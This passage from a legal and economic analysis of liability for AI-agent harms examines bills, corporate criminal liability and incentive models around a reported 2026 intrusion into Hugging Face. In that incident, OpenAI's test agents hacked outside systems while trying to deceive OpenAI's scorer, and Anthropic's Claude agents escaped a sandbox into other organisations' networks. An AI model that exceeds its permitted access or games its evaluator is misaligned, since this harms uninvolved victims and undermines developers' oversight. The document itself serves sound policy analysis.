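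How much the Act would change depends on what the victim must prove. If Hugging Face had to prove only that OpenAI's agents caused its losses, its claim would almost certainly succeed. If it also had to prove carelessness, it would be in much the same position as under state negligence law. Even then, a federal right to recover purely financial losses would be valuable, because California's courts might refuse to compensate for them. But a private claim achieves nothing if the victim prefers not to sue, and Hugging Face chose to work with OpenAI to repair the damage.

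The AI LEAD Act, which Hawley introduced with the Democrat Dick Durbin in 2025, would apply product liability law to AI systems. A Senate Judiciary Committee summary lists claims for defective design, failure to warn, breach of express warranty and unreasonably dangerous defects. The U.S. attorney general, state attorneys general and private plaintiffs could sue. According to the law firm Barnes & Thornburg, the bill would cover suits filed after enactment even if the harm came earlier. It might therefore apply to the July intrusion, unlike a new criminal offence. OpenAI would reply that it never put its research model on the market.

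The AI LEAD Act makes deployers liable for misuse or unauthorised modifications, but lets them ask a court to dismiss them from a case if the developer is available and solvent. This protects a small business that bought a bad product. It is a poor rule for a start-up whose engineer watched an attack and let it continue, because the start-up might be dismissed, leaving the less blameworthy developer to defend the case alone.

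### Limiting liability and overriding state law

Some proposals would protect developers. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Stick the Carrot and the Net* (2025) describes immunity from liability as a "carrot" that a legislature can offer in exchange for audits and disclosure. Senator Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act of 2025, for example, would shield a developer from civil suits over errors when a professional, such as a doctor, uses its product to serve a client, provided the developer publishes certain technical documents. The shield would not cover recklessness. It also would not help OpenAI, because no professional was using the agents to serve a client.

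The Great American Artificial Intelligence Act is more relevant to the pending lawsuits. Trahan and Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, released this 269-page discussion draft in June. Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard* reports that the draft would require large developers to address and disclose catastrophic risks, and would bar states for three years from making or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models".

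California's suit would probably survive under that wording, because nuisance and unfair competition law apply to every business and do not target AI. OpenAI could argue that a court order restricting how it tests models amounts to state regulation of their development, but the draft refers to what a law targets, not to the effect of a particular order.

AB 316, the California law that stops defendants from blaming an autonomous AI, is more exposed. It applies only to AI and expressly names developers. A developer could argue that the law targets development, and California could reply that it concerns the harm an AI causes and leaves companies free to develop models as they like. California has the better argument, though Congress could remove the doubt with an express exception. The Future of Life Institute (2026), a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risks, has drafted a model bill with a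 similar rule that defendants can never use as a defence the claim that an AI model "acted on its own".

Another discussion draft, Senator Marsha Blackburn's Trump America AI Act, would impose on developers and deployers a duty of care to prevent foreseeable harm, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability* (2026). The draft would preempt some state AI rules but let states enact more protective ones. A victim such as Hugging Face would no longer have to argue that OpenAI owed it a duty, but would still have to show that the harm was foreseeable.

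### Failing to prevent a wrong

English law offers a different model in section 199 of the Economic Crime and Corporate Transparency Act 2023. A large organisation commits an offence if a person associated with it, such as an employee or contractor, commits fraud intending to benefit it or its clients. It has a defence if it proves that it had reasonable procedures to prevent fraud, or that it was reasonable to have none. Broadly, an organisation is large if it meets at least two of three tests: more than 250 employees, turnover above £36 million and assets above £18 million. The penalty is an unlimited fine.

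Suppose the jeweller belongs to a large chain, and a salesman passes off glass as diamonds to raise the shop's takings. The chain is guilty even if no manager knew, unless it can prove, for example, that it trained its staff and regularly had stones tested. Prosecutors must prove the salesman's fraud beyond reasonable doubt, but the chain has to prove its precautions only on the balance of probabilities.

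Section 199 would not change the result for OpenAI. It requires a person who committed fraud, so the lack of a principal is as much a problem here as in accessory law. Its list of offences also omits hacking, and the agents were mainly trying to deceive OpenAI's own scorer.

*Make AI Companies Criminally Liable for Preventable Harm* (Slabe, 2026) adapts the offence so that it no longer needs a human wrongdoer. Prosecutors would have to prove that an AI system's conduct caused harm above a statutory threshold, and that the defendant developed and deployed the system. Internal use would count as deployment. The company would then be guilty unless it proved that it had taken reasonable precautions and exercised due diligence to prevent the system from causing such harm, or from materially assisting or encouraging it.

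| Rule | Covers | Conduct | State of mind | Who proves it | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CFAA's basic offence | Any person | Unauthorised access that obtains information | Intention | Prosecutor | Fine or prison |
| Hawley–Murphy bill, operators | Whoever runs the agent | The agent causes damage or loss by hacking | Knowledge or recklessness, depending on the wording | Prosecutor or civil plaintiff | Criminal and civil |
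| Hawley–Murphy bill, developers | Whoever develops the agent | Lack of reasonable safeguards | Knew or should have known that the agent could hack | Prosecutor or civil plaintiff | Criminal and civil |
| Section 199 | Large organisations | An associated person commits fraud | None for the organisation | Prosecutor proves the fraud; company proves its procedures | Unlimited fine |
| Slabe's offence | Companies that develop and deploy AI | The AI causes serious harm | None, but reasonable precautions are a defence | Prosecutor proves the harm; company proves its precautions | Conviction, possibly with orders to reform |

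Slabe prefers this offence to Diamantis's proposal to treat algorithms as employees. Respondeat superior would make a company liable however careful it was, whereas liability for Slabe's offence depends on the company's care. Diamantis would also infer a guilty state of mind from a pattern of harmful conduct, which may be hard to prove. Prosecutors using Slabe's offence would not have to fit an agent's behaviour into the definition of an existing crime.

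This proposal would change OpenAI's position the most. OpenAI developed and deployed the agents, and it could not defend itself by saying that nobody intended the break-in. Hugging Face's repair costs would easily meet a serious-harm threshold of $5,000, the figure that usually applies to civil CFAA claims, but probably not one of $100 million.

Slabe's rule would also make a gap in the evidence count against OpenAI, because the company would bear the burden of proof. When prosecutors must prove fault, uncertainty about who had read the June findings protects OpenAI. Under this rule, it would have to produce the messages and explain them. Based on what it has published, it would struggle to show due diligence.

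Anthropic might be worse off by comparison. It did not know that the internet connection was open, which is a good answer to an allegation of recklessness. But Slabe's defence depends on what the company did to prevent the harm, and Anthropic accepts that checking would have helped.

The words "developed and deployed" create a problem when several companies are involved. A developer that releases a model publicly satisfies both. A start-up that runs another company's model has deployed it without developing it, and a company that writes only the scaffold may have done neither to the model. Replacing "and" with "or" would cover the start-up, which is often the company best placed to stop an attack, but it would also make every small customer a possible defendant.

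American law gives Slabe some support. *Dotterweich* and *Park*, for example, concerned officers who failed to prevent violations. Congress has also made it a crime to wilfully fail to maintain an adequate anti-money-laundering programme, an offence central to TD Bank's guilty plea in 2024. But these precedents are imperfect, because *Park* concerned a misdemeanour and prosecutors of a bank must prove wilfulness, which Slabe would not require.

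Slabe calls the proposal "a negligence offense with the onus of persuasion reversed", which leaves it open to constitutional challenge. In *Patterson v. New York* (1977), the Supreme Court let a state require a murder defendant to prove extreme emotional disturbance, so legislatures may require the accused to prove some defences. But they cannot relieve prosecutors of proving an element of the crime simply by relabelling it as a defence. Under the proposal, jurors who thought it exactly as likely as not that a company had been careful would have to convict it, which is troubling for an offence meant to express moral condemnation.

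### Would these laws discourage testing?

If an accident in a test like OpenAI's can lead to prosecution, a company may test less or avoid looking for past accidents. Anthropic found its incidents because it chose to search its old runs, and a criminal lawyer might have advised against that search.

Slabe answers that a careful laboratory has little to worry about. This is fairly convincing for testing, since a company that released an untested model could hardly prove due diligence. The "should have known" standard in the Hawley–Murphy bill also makes deliberate ignorance a poor strategy. But neither point gives companies much reason to disclose incidents voluntarily. Congress could require them to report incidents and, as a smaller concession than full immunity, bar prosecutors from using promptly filed reports as evidence, while leaving victims free to sue.

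### Small and open-source builders

A broad definition of "developer" could make a volunteer who publishes a free scaffold liable for harm done by a stranger's agent. The volunteer cannot monitor the people who download the scaffold and may have no money for lawyers. Britain's older offence of failing to prevent bribery has no size limit, so it can reach small firms. In 2018 a jury convicted Skansen Interiors, a refurbishment firm with about 30 employees, after rejecting its argument that a business so small needed only simple controls.

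Section 199's size tests would exempt the volunteer. Another model bill from the Future of Life Institute exempts "tooling providers" and deployers and concentrates liability for catastrophic harm on frontier developers. A developer that publishes a model's weights would remain liable for five years for reasonably foreseeable catastrophes. That bill would not have changed the outcome of the Hugging Face intrusion, because the intrusion was not a catastrophe.

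A complete exemption goes too far, because OpenAI's experiment suggests that scaffold decisions can greatly affect how often agents attack infrastructure. A better rule would exempt people who give software away but not companies that sell it, as the EU's product liability directive does. The law can reasonably require a company to explain its safeguards if it sells an agent that works all night without approval.

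### What counts as a reasonable safeguard?

Leake & Andersson's *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers* points out that the AI LEAD Act allows claims over a "manifestly unreasonable" design without expressly defining the term. The same criticism applies to "reasonable safeguards" and "reasonable precautions". Judges and juries routinely apply such terms in negligence cases, but vagueness is more serious in criminal law because people need to know beforehand what is criminal.

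The British government published guidance on section 199 before the offence came into force, covering matters such as assessing risks, training staff and checking that procedures work. An American regulator could publish similar guidance for agents. It might tell companies to test every route out of a sandbox, have someone watch the logs while agents are running, and investigate an escape fully before restarting. Following the guidance should count strongly in a company's favour but should not guarantee acquittal, because a fixed checklist would soon become outdated as models advance.

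Critics also warn about the cost to the industry. Reason's *Josh Hawley and Democrat Allies Target AI* (2025) argued that Hawley's earlier bills would set American AI back. The economist Tyler Cowen, quoted in The Regulatory Review's *AI Providers Should Not Be Liable for Users’ Securities Violations*, thinks AI providers would probably go bankrupt if they were fully liable for everything their systems produce. His warning is much weaker against a law confined to hacking, because a company can avoid that liability without checking every sentence its models write. In July, OpenAI may have needed only to leave the tests switched off until somebody had read the June findings.

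## Comparing what each rule does to safety spending

A company can compare the price of a precaution with the liability it would avoid by taking it. Depending on the liability rule, the company saves money either by being careful or by not finding out that its agents are dangerous.

A hypothetical company runs AI agents that have a 10 per cent chance each year of breaking into a stranger's computers and causing $100 million of harm. A safeguard that costs $3 million a year would cut the chance to 4 per cent. The expected harm (the amount of harm multiplied by its probability) would fall from $10 million a year to $4 million. Spending $3 million to prevent $6 million of expected harm is worthwhile for society, so a good rule should lead the company to do it. In this example, the company cares only about its average yearly costs and, for now, can pay any judgment.

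### Strict liability and negligence

Under strict liability, the company pays for every break-in, however careful it was. Without the safeguard, it expects to pay $10 million a year. With the safeguard, it expects to pay $7 million ($3 million for the safeguard and $4 million for the break-ins that still happen), so it buys the safeguard.

Under negligence, the company pays victims only if it was careless. Judge Learned Hand expressed the test as a formula in *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947): a defendant is careless if a precaution would have cost less than the expected harm it would have prevented. A company without the safeguard fails that test and expects to pay $10 million. A company with it pays $3 million for the safeguard and nothing to victims, who bear the remaining $4 million of expected harm. The company therefore buys the safeguard under this rule too, but saves $7 million,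 rather than the $3 million it would save if it also had to pay for the remaining harm.

The two rules differ more in their effect on whether the company runs the agents at all. If the agents earn $5 million a year before any of these costs, the company would lose $2 million a year under strict liability and shut them down. Under negligence it would make $2 million a year and keep running them, although they cost society more than they earn. Arlen and Kraakman (1997), in *Controlling Corporate Misconduct*, which compares ways of making companies liable for their employees' wrongs, count this difference as a major advantage of strict liability.

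Ramakrishnan's *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) prefers negligence for AI partly because developers do not collect all the benefits of their work. If the agents' work were worth another $4 million a year to people who pay nothing for it, society would gain by keeping them running, but strict liability would still shut them down. This argument is strong for agents that find flaws in widely used software, but weak for the Australian agent described in Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026), which allegedly hacked a booking system to get its user into a full fitness class and bumped someone else.

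Negligence works this well only if courts can recognise carelessness. Ryan Calo, a law professor, told Axios that courts are unlikely to impose strict liability on AI makers if they see AI as socially useful, so plaintiffs will have to prove negligence while standards of reasonable care are still emerging. In the example, the company buys the safeguard only if victims would win more than 30 per cent of their cases against a company that lacked it. Ramakrishnan would make those cases easier to win by letting a jury infer carelessness when an agent does something that would be a crime or an intentional wrong if a human did it. Companies could still defend themselves by proving they had been careful.

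### The incentive not to know

Now suppose that the company is liable only if it knew about the danger, and that only a monitoring system costing $1 million a year would reveal it. A company that doesn't monitor pays nothing. One that monitors and then buys the safeguard pays $4 million, and one that monitors but doesn't act on what it finds expects to pay $11 million. Monitoring is therefore attractive only to a company that is also willing to fix the danger.

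| Rule | Expected yearly cost of doing nothing | Expected yearly cost of being careful | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict liability | $10m | $7m | Being careful |
| Negligence, well applied | $10m | $3m | Being careful |
| Liability only with knowledge | $0 | $4m, including monitoring | Doing nothing |
| The same, if courts catch wilful blindness in half of cases | $5m | $4m, including monitoring | Being careful |

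Society loses $2 million a year when the company doesn't monitor, because monitoring, the safeguard and the remaining harm together cost $8 million, while doing nothing causes $10 million in harm. If the company also needed the monitoring system under the other two rules, being careful would cost it $8 million under strict liability and $4 million under negligence, and it would still choose to be careful under either rule.

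This is a serious weakness of accessory liability, because most accessory rules require knowledge or something close to it. Treating wilful blindness as knowledge helps only if courts catch it in more than 40 per cent of the cases where harm occurs. At 40 per cent, a company that does not look expects to pay $4 million, the same as one that looks and fixes the problem.

Courts will probably catch it less often than that, because a company that never suspected the danger is not wilfully blind. Doubling the penalty to $200 million would lower the necessary rate to 20 per cent. A legislature could also penalise a company for failing to monitor, whatever the company suspected. In the example, any such penalty above $40 million per break-in would make monitoring the cheaper choice.

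Companies have other reasons to monitor their agents, such as finding bugs or improving a product. But those benefits would have to exceed $4 million a year to change the result here, because a company that monitors its agents must also pay for the safeguard or accept the liability.

Negligence creates a milder version of the same problem. A commenter in the online discussion *We should push for no-fault liability for actions taken by AI* argues that negligence could discourage companies from producing evidence of risk, since a plaintiff might later use it against them. A court can find that a reasonable company would have looked for the risk, but this is hard to establish in a field with few settled standards. Ramakrishnan concludes that any liability for damages discourages developers from investigating and disclosing harm, and that strict liability and negligence are each worse in one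 respect. He suggests that legislatures consider extra damages against developers that did not take reasonable steps to discover and disclose the harm they caused.

### Harm that nobody traces to the company

Under strict liability, a company that will pay for the harm anyway has no reason to avoid learning about a danger. But the company pays nothing if the victim never notices the break-in, cannot trace it or decides not to sue. It buys the safeguard under strict liability only if more than half of break-ins lead to payment, compared with more than 30 per cent under negligence.

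For break-ins by agents, the figure could easily be below half. Neither of the two organisations that Anthropic managed to reach had noticed Claude in its systems. *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way* (Porcaro, 2026) cites a Reuters report that Hugging Face had contacted the FBI before OpenAI realised it was responsible. Hugging Face then worked with OpenAI instead of suing, which Slabe considers rational for a smaller company that depends on the wider industry.

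The textbook remedy is to set damages at the harm divided by the probability of detection. If victims trace 40 per cent of break-ins, a court that awards $250 million for each $100 million of harm restores the company's expected cost to $10 million. This works only if the company cannot change the probability of detection, but monitoring its agents changes that probability a great deal.

Jennifer Arlen, a law professor at New York University, identified the difficulty in *The Potentially Perverse Effects of Corporate Criminal Liability* (1994). Monitoring deters some wrongs by employees, but it also produces evidence of those that still occur. Arlen and Kraakman give the example of a firm where five employees break the law without monitoring, and the authorities detect one wrong in five. With monitoring, only three employees break the law, but the authorities detect half of the wrongs. The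 firm's expected number of penalties rises from one to one and a half, so it will not monitor, however large the penalty is. They note that securities firms produce such evidence when they record phone calls. Prosecutors obtained evidence against the trading firm Princeton/Newport from its own tapes.

Agent logs could have the same effect. Suppose victims trace 30 per cent of break-ins without the monitoring system, and the system's logs make every break-in traceable. Under strict liability, a company that does nothing expects to pay $3 million. A company that monitors and buys the safeguard expects to pay $8 million, even though it has cut the expected harm from $10 million to $4 million. Tripling the damages widens the gap: the first company then expects to pay $9 million and the second $16 million.

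In most settings, Arlen and Kraakman prefer a high penalty with a large reduction for companies that monitor, investigate and report. A company that reports a break-in might owe $100 million, while one that stays silent and gets caught might owe about $333 million, which is the harm divided by 30 per cent. Doing nothing then costs $10 million a year and being careful costs $8 million. The company that reports still pays for the harm, so it also has a reason not to run agents that do more harm than good.

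The reduction must depend on real monitoring. Laufer, in *Corporate Liability, Risk Shifting, and the Paradox of Compliance*, warns that some firms buy only enough compliance to shift the blame to individual employees, and then take less care. *Deterring Corporate Crime* (2022) also argues against exempting a company solely because its compliance programme appears effective. An AI company's prompt disclosure of a break-in is better evidence of real monitoring than a written policy, because a company with a sham programme is unlikely to volunteer the information.

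### Companies that cannot pay

A company cannot lose more than it has. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) gives the example of an electric utility with $100 million in assets that builds a nuclear plant capable of causing billions of dollars in losses. The utility itself would lose at most $100 million in the worst accident.

In the AI example, a company with $40 million expects to lose $4 million a year under strict liability without the safeguard. With it, the company expects to lose $4.6 million, which is the safeguard's $3 million price plus a 4 per cent chance of losing all $40 million. A company therefore buys the safeguard only if it has more than $50 million. Under negligence, the threshold falls to $30 million, because a company that buys the safeguard escapes liability entirely rather than just reducing its chance of ruin.

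Shavell treated care as an effort that does not use up the company's money. *On the Judgment Proof Problem* finds that if care does cost money, strict liability can produce more of it than negligence. In this example, counting that cost lowers the strict-liability threshold only slightly, from $50 million to $48 million, because the company can't lose money it has already spent on the safeguard. Negligence still works better here.

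Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan, in *Upgrading the Theory of Tort Law Failures*, examine limited assets together with defendants who escape suit. The two problems combined can matter even when neither would alone. A company that has $80 million and pays for 60 per cent of its break-ins is above both strict-liability thresholds, but it goes without the safeguard because it expects to pay $4.92 million with it and $4.8 million without it.

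The largest AI companies could pay $100 million, but a start-up might not be able to, and a large company can place its agents in a subsidiary with few assets. *Liability and Large-Scale, Long-Term Hazards* (Ringleb and Wiggins, 1990) found evidence of something similar, linking the growing threat of liability to a rise in the number of small companies in hazardous industries.

A large enough disaster would bankrupt anyone. Ramakrishnan imagines a developer with less than $1 trillion that can release a model in two ways. Each has a 1 per cent chance of causing a disaster, but the damage would be $1 trillion with one and $5 trillion with the other, which is more profitable. Strict liability gives the developer no reason to choose the safer release, because either disaster would bankrupt it. A negligence rule may give it one, because the extra precaution could persuade a jury that it was not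 at fault. He adds that a developer already facing ruinous claims may take bigger risks in the hope of earning enough to survive.

### Insurance

Compulsory insurance can restore the incentive if insurers can check what a company does. The company with $40 million would not choose to insure itself for $100 million, because 60 per cent of the premium would cover losses that otherwise fall on victims. Suppose the law requires it to, and the insurer can verify the safeguard. The insurer then charges $10 million a year without the safeguard and $4 million with it, so the company buys it and saves $3 million after paying for it. If the insurer cannot verify the safeguard and charges every company the same premium, the company gains nothing by buying it.

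Shavell (2005) reaches both conclusions in *Minimum Asset Requirements and Compulsory Liability Insurance*, and warns that such requirements may also keep out companies whose activities are worthwhile. An insurer could check for an approval step or a sealed network connection fairly easily, but would find it much harder to judge whether a developer had trained its model well.

Insurers have been cautious about AI. In January 2026 Verisk, which drafts standard policy wordings for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI. Some harms may be uninsurable. Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026) argues for strict liability on frontier developers because a single failure could do more damage than any victim, deployer or insurer could absorb. But the developer probably couldn't absorb that loss either, so strict liability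 for the disaster itself would still leave too little incentive to prevent it.

### Weil's case for punitive damages

The law professor Gabriel Weil tries to solve this problem by charging companies for the risk of a disaster before one happens. His *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024) combines strict liability with punitive damages, paid on top of compensation. He would also require developers to insure the training and deployment of advanced systems, and put part of the punitive damages into an AI safety fund. The Berkman Klein Center's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic AI Risk* describes a later version in which the required insurance rises with a model's dangerous capabilities.

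Suppose the flaw behind the $100 million break-ins also creates a 0.1 per cent yearly chance of a $50 billion disaster, and the company has $10 billion. The disaster adds $50 million a year to expected harm but only $10 million to what the company expects to lose. To charge it for the missing $40 million, a court could add $400 million in punitive damages to each ordinary break-in, since those happen on average once every ten years.

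The company might prevent only the smaller incidents. In this example it would pay up to $50 million a year to eliminate them, even if the chance of disaster stayed the same. Weil concedes this in a reply to a comment on *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*. He would base punitive damages heavily on how closely the two risks are correlated, so that a company would pay more for a break-in if preventing it would also have made a disaster less likely. That is the right principle, but a court would have to estimate how closely the break-in was connected to a kind of disaster that has never happened.

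American law is also some way from allowing this. California permits punitive damages only on clear and convincing evidence of malice, oppression or fraud, which again gives companies a reason to avoid learning about risks. The U.S. Supreme Court held in *Philip Morris USA v. Williams* (2007) that a jury may not use punitive damages to punish a defendant directly for harming people outside the lawsuit. A company would argue that charging it for a disaster that harmed nobody is even harder to justify.

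Weil and Ramakrishnan disagree most about how much to rely on liability. Weil's *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (2024) replies to an article in which Ramakrishnan and two co-authors gave tort law a secondary role. Weil mainly argues that liability makes companies bear the risks they impose on others, without regulators having to work out the best precautions. Ramakrishnan thinks independent experts must be able to check developers before harm occurs, because liability discourages the companies that know most about the risks from studying them. The numbers here support Ramakrishnan on monitoring and Weil on safeguards that only the company knows how to design.

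### Criminal and civil sanctions

In the simple example, a fine and a damages award of the same size have the same effect, but they differ in practice because a conviction carries stigma, individuals can go to prison, and insurance seldom covers either.

*Battle for our Souls* (2023), by Arlen and Lewis Kornhauser, draws on psychological evidence that people care about others and respond to social condemnation as well as to penalties. It concludes that effective deterrence requires liability for both individuals and companies. Slabe adds that damages only move money between parties, whereas a court that convicts a company could order it to withdraw a model or place it on probation with a supervised compliance programme. By contrast, a participant in the no-fault liability discussion compares an AI agent to a dog, arguing that an owner should pay if his dog bites somebody but that it would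 be absurd to treat him as if he had bitten the victim.

The threat of prison matters because few employees could pay $100 million. A manager may also worry more about prison than about a fine that falls on shareholders. But crimes punishable by prison usually require knowledge or intention, so the threat can discourage managers from asking questions. It can also discourage an engineer from reporting an agent's escape that she failed to stop.

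Companies therefore have an important role in exposing wrongdoing by their own employees, but strict corporate liability gives them little reason to do so. Arlen told Corporate Crime Reporter, in *NYU Law Professor Jennifer Arlen on Corporate Crime and Prosecutorial Discretion*, that such liability "will not induce firms to self report and cooperate". The Justice Department's antitrust division has long offered leniency to companies that report their own cartels. A company whose pricing agents had joined a cartel by email would have good reason to search their messages before a competitor searched its own agents' messages.

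Penalties can also be too harsh. The accounting firm Arthur Andersen collapsed around the time of its 2002 conviction, which the Supreme Court later overturned. Hamdani and Klement show that the threat of destroying a professional firm may discourage it from monitoring for misconduct, and that civil fines can sometimes deter better.

Companies can usually insure against civil compensation, which makes victims more likely to be paid. But if the insurer cannot check a company's precautions, the company has less incentive to take them. California does not allow insurance for wilful acts or punitive damages, so a company there would have to pay the punitive damages Weil proposes itself, up to the limit of its assets, even if insurance were compulsory.

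### Dividing the cost among the three roles

When one company trains the model, builds the scaffold and deploys the agent, as OpenAI did, it gets the full benefit of any precaution. If three companies share the work, the law should ideally put the cost on whichever of them can prevent the harm most cheaply.

Suppose any one of the model developer, the scaffold builder and the deployer could cut the chance of a break-in from 10 to 4 per cent. The developer would have to spend $3 million on retraining, the builder $1 million on adding approval steps, and the deployer $5 million on hiring people to watch the agents. The builder can do it most cheaply. Even if only the deployer is liable, it can pay the builder anything between $1 million and $5 million to add the approval steps, and both will be better off. Gabison and Xian (2025), in *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic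 systems*, draw on this idea from the economist Ronald Coase to argue that AI providers and users should divide liability by contract once the law has made clear who is liable.

Which safety measure is cheapest depends on the number of customers. If the same model flaw affects 100 deployers, each with its own scaffold, the developer can fix it once for $3 million, while 100 builders would spend a total of $100 million on approval steps. Gabison and Xian write that AI providers can probably avoid accidents most cheaply, since users may be unable to recognise a defect or change how the agent works. They add that providers resist liability because they cannot predict what their customers will do. Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel, told Axios that frontier laboratories are often best placed to bear primary responsibility, but that companies that host or deploy models may deserve a share.

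The developer is therefore the natural party to fix an agent's tendency to probe forbidden systems, and the scaffold builder is the natural party to limit the agent's permissions. Normally only the deployer knows whether the agent is sorting photographs or working on a hospital's network, where it needs closer supervision.

Splitting liability equally can leave no company with enough reason to install a safeguard. If only the developer can install the $3 million safeguard and each company pays a third of the damages, installing it reduces the developer's share of expected damages by only $2 million. Under strict liability, the developer would have to bear more than half of the damages for the safeguard to be worth installing. Negligence gives the developer a stronger incentive, because a developer that is the only careless party pays the full $10 million of expected damages.

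Joint liability, under which a victim can collect the whole loss from any responsible party, protects victims when a deployer is insolvent. If the loss is $100 million and the deployer has only $10 million, a solvent developer who is jointly liable must pay the other $90 million. The developer can then claim contribution, meaning repayment of the deployer's share, but the deployer has no money left to repay it. The developer therefore has a reason to vet its customers or require them to carry insurance. Many states now limit defendants to their own share of the fault for at least some losses, which weakens that incentive. The developer's risk is greater in antitrust cases, because the Supreme Court held in *Texas Industries v. Radcliff* (1981) that federal law gives a price-fixer no right to contribution from the others.

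Companies can also move the cost through indemnities. For example, a deployer can promise to cover a developer's losses from any claim caused by the deployer's agents. The victim can still sue the developer, and the promise is worth only what the deployer can pay. The indemnity also removes much of the developer's incentive to improve the model, unless the deployer can tell good training from bad and will pay for it. In California, an indemnity for a future act is void if the indemnified person knows the act is unlawful when doing it. A developer could therefore pass on the cost of its carelessness, but not the cost of knowingly helping a crime.

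### Evidence from other industries

Studies of other industries support parts of this analysis, although none measures what happens when the defendant's product chooses its own targets.

Boomhower's *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow* (2019) studied a Texas rule that required oil and gas producers to show they could pay for environmental damage. Some small producers left the industry, especially ones with poor environmental records, and environmental outcomes improved. Shavell's analysis would predict these results, including the loss of some small firms.

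Holding manufacturers liable can also make users less careful. In 1994 Congress ended most manufacturer liability for accidents involving small aircraft more than 18 years old. Helland and Tabarrok, in *Product Liability and Moral Hazard* (2012), found that an aircraft became less likely to have an accident once it passed that age, apparently because pilots and owners took more care. Deployers also control when and where their agents run, but unlike pilots they mostly endanger strangers rather than themselves. Ending developers' liability would therefore do less to make deployers careful, unless deployers were liable themselves.

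Lawsuits can also uncover defects. Ramakrishnan cites a 2016 study by Reynolds, which found that investigations by private litigators directly helped start car recalls. This favours rules that make plaintiffs examine how a company made its decisions, because a plaintiff who can win without proving fault has less reason to investigate.

Bad publicity may deter companies more than damages do, but its effect is probably weaker when the victims are strangers. Karpoff and Lott found in 1993 that lost reputation made up most of the cost to companies accused of fraud, which often harms customers or business partners. Karpoff, Lott and Wehrly found in 2005 that when companies violated environmental rules, their market value fell by about as much as their legal penalties, so there was little sign of a separate loss of reputation. A break-in by AI agents at another company is more like pollution, because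 the victim is usually a stranger, unless customers conclude that the agents might attack them next.

Liability can increase or reduce innovation. Viscusi and Moore (1993) found that manufacturers with higher product liability costs generally spent more on research, until those costs became very high. Galasso and Luo, in *When Does Product Liability Risk Chill Innovation?* (2022), studied a surge in lawsuits against companies that supplied polymers for medical implants. Innovation in implants fell sharply, but patenting of the polymers did not. A polymer supplier earned little from implants compared with the damages it might owe, so it could stop selling to implant makers. A model developer might likewise stop supplying small deployers in risky fields if it were jointly liable for everything they did.

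### What companies and lawyers did after July 2026

Clyde & Co's *When AI Becomes the Threat Actor* (2026) appeared on 24 July, three days after OpenAI publicly accepted that its models were responsible for the Hugging Face intrusion. In response to the intrusion, Vorys advised companies to set approval procedures for tests of highly capable models, decide in advance who must be told about anomalies, and check their cyber, professional and directors' insurance for gaps. Much of this advice would make companies better informed, despite the incentive not to know.

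State officials made it harder for a company to benefit from missing evidence. More than a dozen attorneys general asked OpenAI to preserve documents about the incident, and Alabama issued a subpoena on 24 August under its consumer-protection laws. But a company cannot preserve records it never created. Mackenzie Arnold and Stephan Llerena, whose analysis Slabe cites, concluded that new state AI laws arguably did not even require anyone to report the incident.

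The AI companies disclosed more than the example would predict. Anthropic voluntarily reported incidents that two of its victims had not noticed. The known losses were modest, so disclosure did not expose Anthropic to damages close to $100 million. Silence could have been very costly if someone else had later found the evidence.

The order of events still fits the incentive not to know. Anthropic had held the records of its test runs for months, but searched them only after OpenAI's disclosure. That disclosure gave any company with similar tests a specific reason to suspect that its own agents had escaped, so a court could more easily find the company wilfully blind if it refused to check. Before July, it could plausibly have said that the possibility had not occurred to it.
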